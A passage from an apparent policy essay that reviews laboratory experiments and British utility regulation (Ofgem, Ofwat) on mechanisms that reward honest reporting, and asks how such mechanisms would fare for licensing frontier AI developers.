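Other payment rules have the same problem. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the incentives of a different elicitation method also increased false reports, because people misunderstood the incentives. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of such experiments, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. Telling people that honesty is their best strategy may help more than explaining the arithmetic. *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*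 (Serizawa, Shimada and Tse, 2024) studied second-price auctions, where honest bidding is always best, and found that people bid honestly more often after a quiz that hinted at this.

A regulator could not stop an AI developer from calculating its payoffs, but it could make mistakes more expensive. In the urn experiment, a report that was wrong by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of winning by only one point. A developer choosing between two licences makes one large decision instead of a finely graded one, and the regulator can raise the stakes up to what the developer can pay.

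### Direct tests of side bets

Menus without side bets have worked fairly well in the laboratory. In Hoppe's *An Experimental Test of Adverse Selection Theory*, an experiment with 954 participants, sellers could offer menus to buyers with private information, and the results largely matched the theory.

Nishimura (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions*, tested the side bets themselves on 150 students in Japan. The students bid in fixed pairs for 40 rounds. Each student's valuation was 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 points, and the other student had the same valuation with probability 0.4 and each different one with probability 0.15. Some pairs played a second-price auction with this side bet added:

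| Other student's bid | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side bet pays | 18 | 12 | 0 | −18 | −42 |

The remaining pairs of students played a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, with a side bet that depended on both bids. Points raised a student's chance of winning a fixed prize, to limit the effect of risk aversion. If the other student bids honestly, a student with a valuation of 40 expects to earn 15 in the auction and lose 15 on the bet. The bet also cancels the expected profit at every other valuation.

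The seller's average revenue was 24% above the prediction in the first-price auction and 83% above it in the second-price auction, because students bid more than their valuations. The students lost an average of 4.4 points per round in the first-price auction and 11.7 in the second-price one. Real bidders facing such losses would refuse to take part, but the students could not.

Experience helped only in the first-price version, where revenue in the last ten rounds was close to the prediction. In the second-price version, only 35% of bids were honest, although honesty was the best strategy whatever the other student did. Students may have overbid out of spite, since a high bid reduces what the other student's side bet pays. But overbidding is also common in ordinary second-price auctions, and Nishimura did not run one for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the overbidding the side bets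 caused.

AI developers have commercial reasons to hurt their rivals. With the charge described earlier that depends on the other developer's report, a developer makes its rival 66.67 worse off by reporting "risky" instead of "safe". There was also collusion in the experiment. One pair bid zero in every round from the 18th to the last, so the seller paid each of them 18 points per round. One of them said afterwards that he had started bidding zero to establish cooperation.

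Bets on an independent signal have worked much better. In an experiment reported in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich, 2009), ten people lay in a brain scanner and learned whether a public good was worth a lot or a little to them. They then reported this value. If the group provided the good, each person paid a higher tax when their report differed from what a computer program inferred from the scan. The program was often wrong. Participants were told that it had been right 60% of the time in an earlier trial, and it was right 56% of the time in the experiment.

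They nevertheless told the truth almost every time. People with low values misreported in 3.5% of cases and people with high values in 0.5%. The group obtained 93% of the benefit it could have had if everyone's values were known, compared with 23% for the best possible scheme without such a signal. This is the closest laboratory experiment to the running example, because both have two types and a noisy signal that no rival can influence. But the sample was tiny, and participants did not learn their results until the experiment ended, so they could not react to an unlucky penalty. According to Nishimura, later experiments that replaced the scanner with computer-generated signals also went well.

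### The truth serum in surveys

In 2013, Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec tested the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Their questionnaires asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was exaggerating or mistaken. People paid by their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items than control groups did, even when Weaver and Prelec also paid them to claim more. Some participants received the payments without any explanation and still became more honest as the survey went on.

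The result with competing payments matters most for AI because a developer gains from reporting a low risk. But that gain could be millions of times larger than the payments in a survey. The method is also much better suited to the questionnaires' topics, which many respondents knew something about, than to a secret test result.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in 2012 to ask psychologists about their own questionable research practices. They wrote to 5,964 academics in the United States and received 2,155 responses. All respondents could direct a donation to charity, and the researchers told a randomly chosen group that honest answers would increase their donations.

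| Admitted practice | Ordinary survey | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The difference was small for practices that many psychologists considered acceptable and proportionally largest for falsifying data. Nobody could check the answers, so higher admission rates are only indirect evidence of honesty. The promise that honesty would be rewarded may have influenced respondents more than the scoring formula, which presumably few of them worked through. A company that would lose a licence by admitting a danger has far more at stake than an anonymous psychologist.

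### Funding for drug research

Public agencies that pay for early drug research face a similar problem, because companies know their own costs. In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Government Funding Allocation in Pharmaceutical R&D*, Xu, Zhou and Zhu designed a funding rule that makes honest cost reports the best strategy, then tested it on 396 people recruited online. Each person played one of three firms, with a cost between 100 and 200. A completed project was worth 220 to the funder, whose budget was 60, 200 or 500.

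Xu and colleagues compared their rule with a first-price auction, in which the funder pays firms what they report, starting with the lowest. Reports differed from true costs by 1 to 2 on average under their rule, compared with about 12 under the auction. But the funder's payoffs under the two methods were statistically indistinguishable with the small and medium budgets, and with the large budget the auction earned it about 17.5 more per firm.

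The auction did well because people asked for less money than the theory predicted. In a second experiment with 266 participants, reminding people that they might lose the funding lowered their reports by 7.6, and reminding them that competitors were unpredictable lowered their reports by 7.9. This caution saved the funder money but made the reports less informative about costs. A regulator that needs the information itself, as in the running example, would still prefer honest reports.

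The evidence for honesty is weaker than it looks. Under the designed rule with the large budget, every report up to 160 leads to the same outcome, so a firm with a cost of 120 would do just as well by reporting 150. Participants also saw a description of the theoretical solution before they answered. They earned 80 cents for taking part, plus $1.20 and entry into a $10 lottery if they beat both competitors, so the bonus did not directly reward maximising profit. The experiment does not test side bets, because the firms' costs were unrelated and no payment depended on a later event.

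### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

British regulators have offered menus of contracts to companies with much more at stake. Regional monopolies run Britain's electricity networks, and the regulator Ofgem limits what they can charge. Ofgem must decide in advance how much investment to allow for, and the companies have a reason to exaggerate their needs because they keep part of any money they don't spend.

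In 2004, Ofgem offered the 14 local distribution networks a menu of contracts that it later named the Information Quality Incentive. Consultants estimated how much each company needed to spend, and each company's terms depended on its own forecast as a percentage of that estimate. The table shows three of the choices, with all amounts given as percentages of the consultants' estimate.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 140 |
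|---|---|---|---|
| Spending allowance | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Company's share of any underspend or overspend | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed payment to the company | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Company's gain if it spends 100 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Company's gain if it spends 120 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Company's gain if it spends 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | −7.4 |

A company that forecasts 100 and spends 100 has spent 5 less than its allowance. It keeps 40% of that, or 2, and receives the fixed payment of 2.5, for a total of 4.5. In each of the last three rows, the company gains most, or loses least, if its forecast matches what it spends. A company with low costs prefers the 40% share because it expects to underspend, while one with high costs prefers to bear only 20% of its overspend.

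The menu resembled a scoring rule because the payment depended on both a forecast and a later result. It let companies with low costs keep a rent rather than extracting the full surplus. Small exaggerations cost companies very little, which is the same weakness that Danz and colleagues found in the laboratory. A company that expected to spend 100 and forecast 110 lost less than 0.3% of the consultants' estimate.

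A larger problem is that a company earns the most by forecasting honestly only if its forecast cannot influence the regulator's own estimate. Suppose a company needs to spend 100 but forecasts 120, and persuades the regulator to raise its estimate to 120 as well. The company gets the terms in the first column, scaled up by a fifth, with an allowance of 126 and a fixed payment of 3. If it spends 100, it gains 13.4 instead of 4.5. Even if the estimate rose only to 105, the company would gain about 5.8. Regulators find it hard to avoid this influence because much of what they know about costs comes from the companies.

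Ofgem used versions of the menu for more than a decade, for gas as well as electricity. Under the price controls that began in 2013 and 2015, network companies generally spent well below their allowances and earned high returns. An underspend can result from real savings or from an inflated forecast, and the menu does not show which. Ofgem dropped the menu for the controls that began in 2021, amid doubts that such a complicated scheme had made forecasts more accurate. It introduced rewards and penalties for the quality of business plans instead, and let companies keep a larger share of savings where it was more confident in its own cost estimates.

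### Ofwat's menus for water companies

Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, used a similar menu for capital spending in its 2009 price review and extended the approach to most of the companies' spending in its 2014 review. The 18 companies made their final choices in early 2015, after Ofwat had set its cost estimates, so the choices came too late for companies to influence the estimates or for Ofwat to learn from them when setting the estimates. Companies still had a reason to exaggerate their costs in the business plans they submitted earlier, because Ofwat examined those plans while setting the estimates.

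For 2020 to 2025, Ofwat dropped the menu and compared each company's requested spending with its own estimate. A company that asked for much more than Ofwat thought efficient bore a larger share of any overspend and kept a smaller share of any saving. This gives companies a simpler reason to submit modest plans, but it relies on Ofwat's estimate being good. A company that honestly reports unusually high costs gets worse terms.

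An AI regulator that offered a side bet would have to set the odds before asking the developer for its report, and would need a source for those odds other than the developer. If a developer could persuade the regulator that both safe and risky models have incidents more often than they really do, the regulator could set the fine too low to deter a false report.

### Differences from frontier AI

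| Case | Stakes | Repetition | Participants | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn experiment | $8 prize | 10 rounds | Individual students | True chance known to the experimenter |
| Auction with side bets | About $18 | 40 rounds | Two per auction | The other student's bid |
| Brain-scan experiment | A few dollars | 50 decisions | 10 people | A noisy scan |
| Truth serum surveys | Small payments or donations | One survey | Many respondents | Other people's answers |
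| Drug-funding experiment | Up to about $12 | One or two decisions | Three per group | None |
| Ofgem and Ofwat | Millions of pounds | Every five to eight years | 14 and 18 companies | Audited spending |
| Frontier AI developer | Possibly billions of dollars | A few major releases | A handful of companies | Incidents, often disputed or rare |

An AI company has more at stake than a student in a laboratory experiment and can hire people to analyse a contract, so it should make fewer simple mistakes. But it also has more reason to try to influence the regulator's estimates or the outcome, which the students could not do. The network companies are therefore a better guide to how a large developer would behave, and their experience is less encouraging than the laboratory results.

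The British regulators also had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. They could compare many companies that do nearly the same work, and they learned what each company had spent within a few years. If an energy network spends less than it forecast, the difference appears in its accounts. But a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of whether a developer's risk estimate was honest.

Repeated reviews also affect AI developers differently from energy networks. A network that spends little now may get a lower allowance at the next review, which gives it a reason to hide how cheaply it can operate. A developer may bring a very different model to each review, so its past results reveal less about the next model. It also has fewer chances to learn how the contract works. In Nishimura's first-price auction, revenue came close to the prediction only after about 30 rounds, which is more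 than the number of major models most developers will ever submit for a licence.
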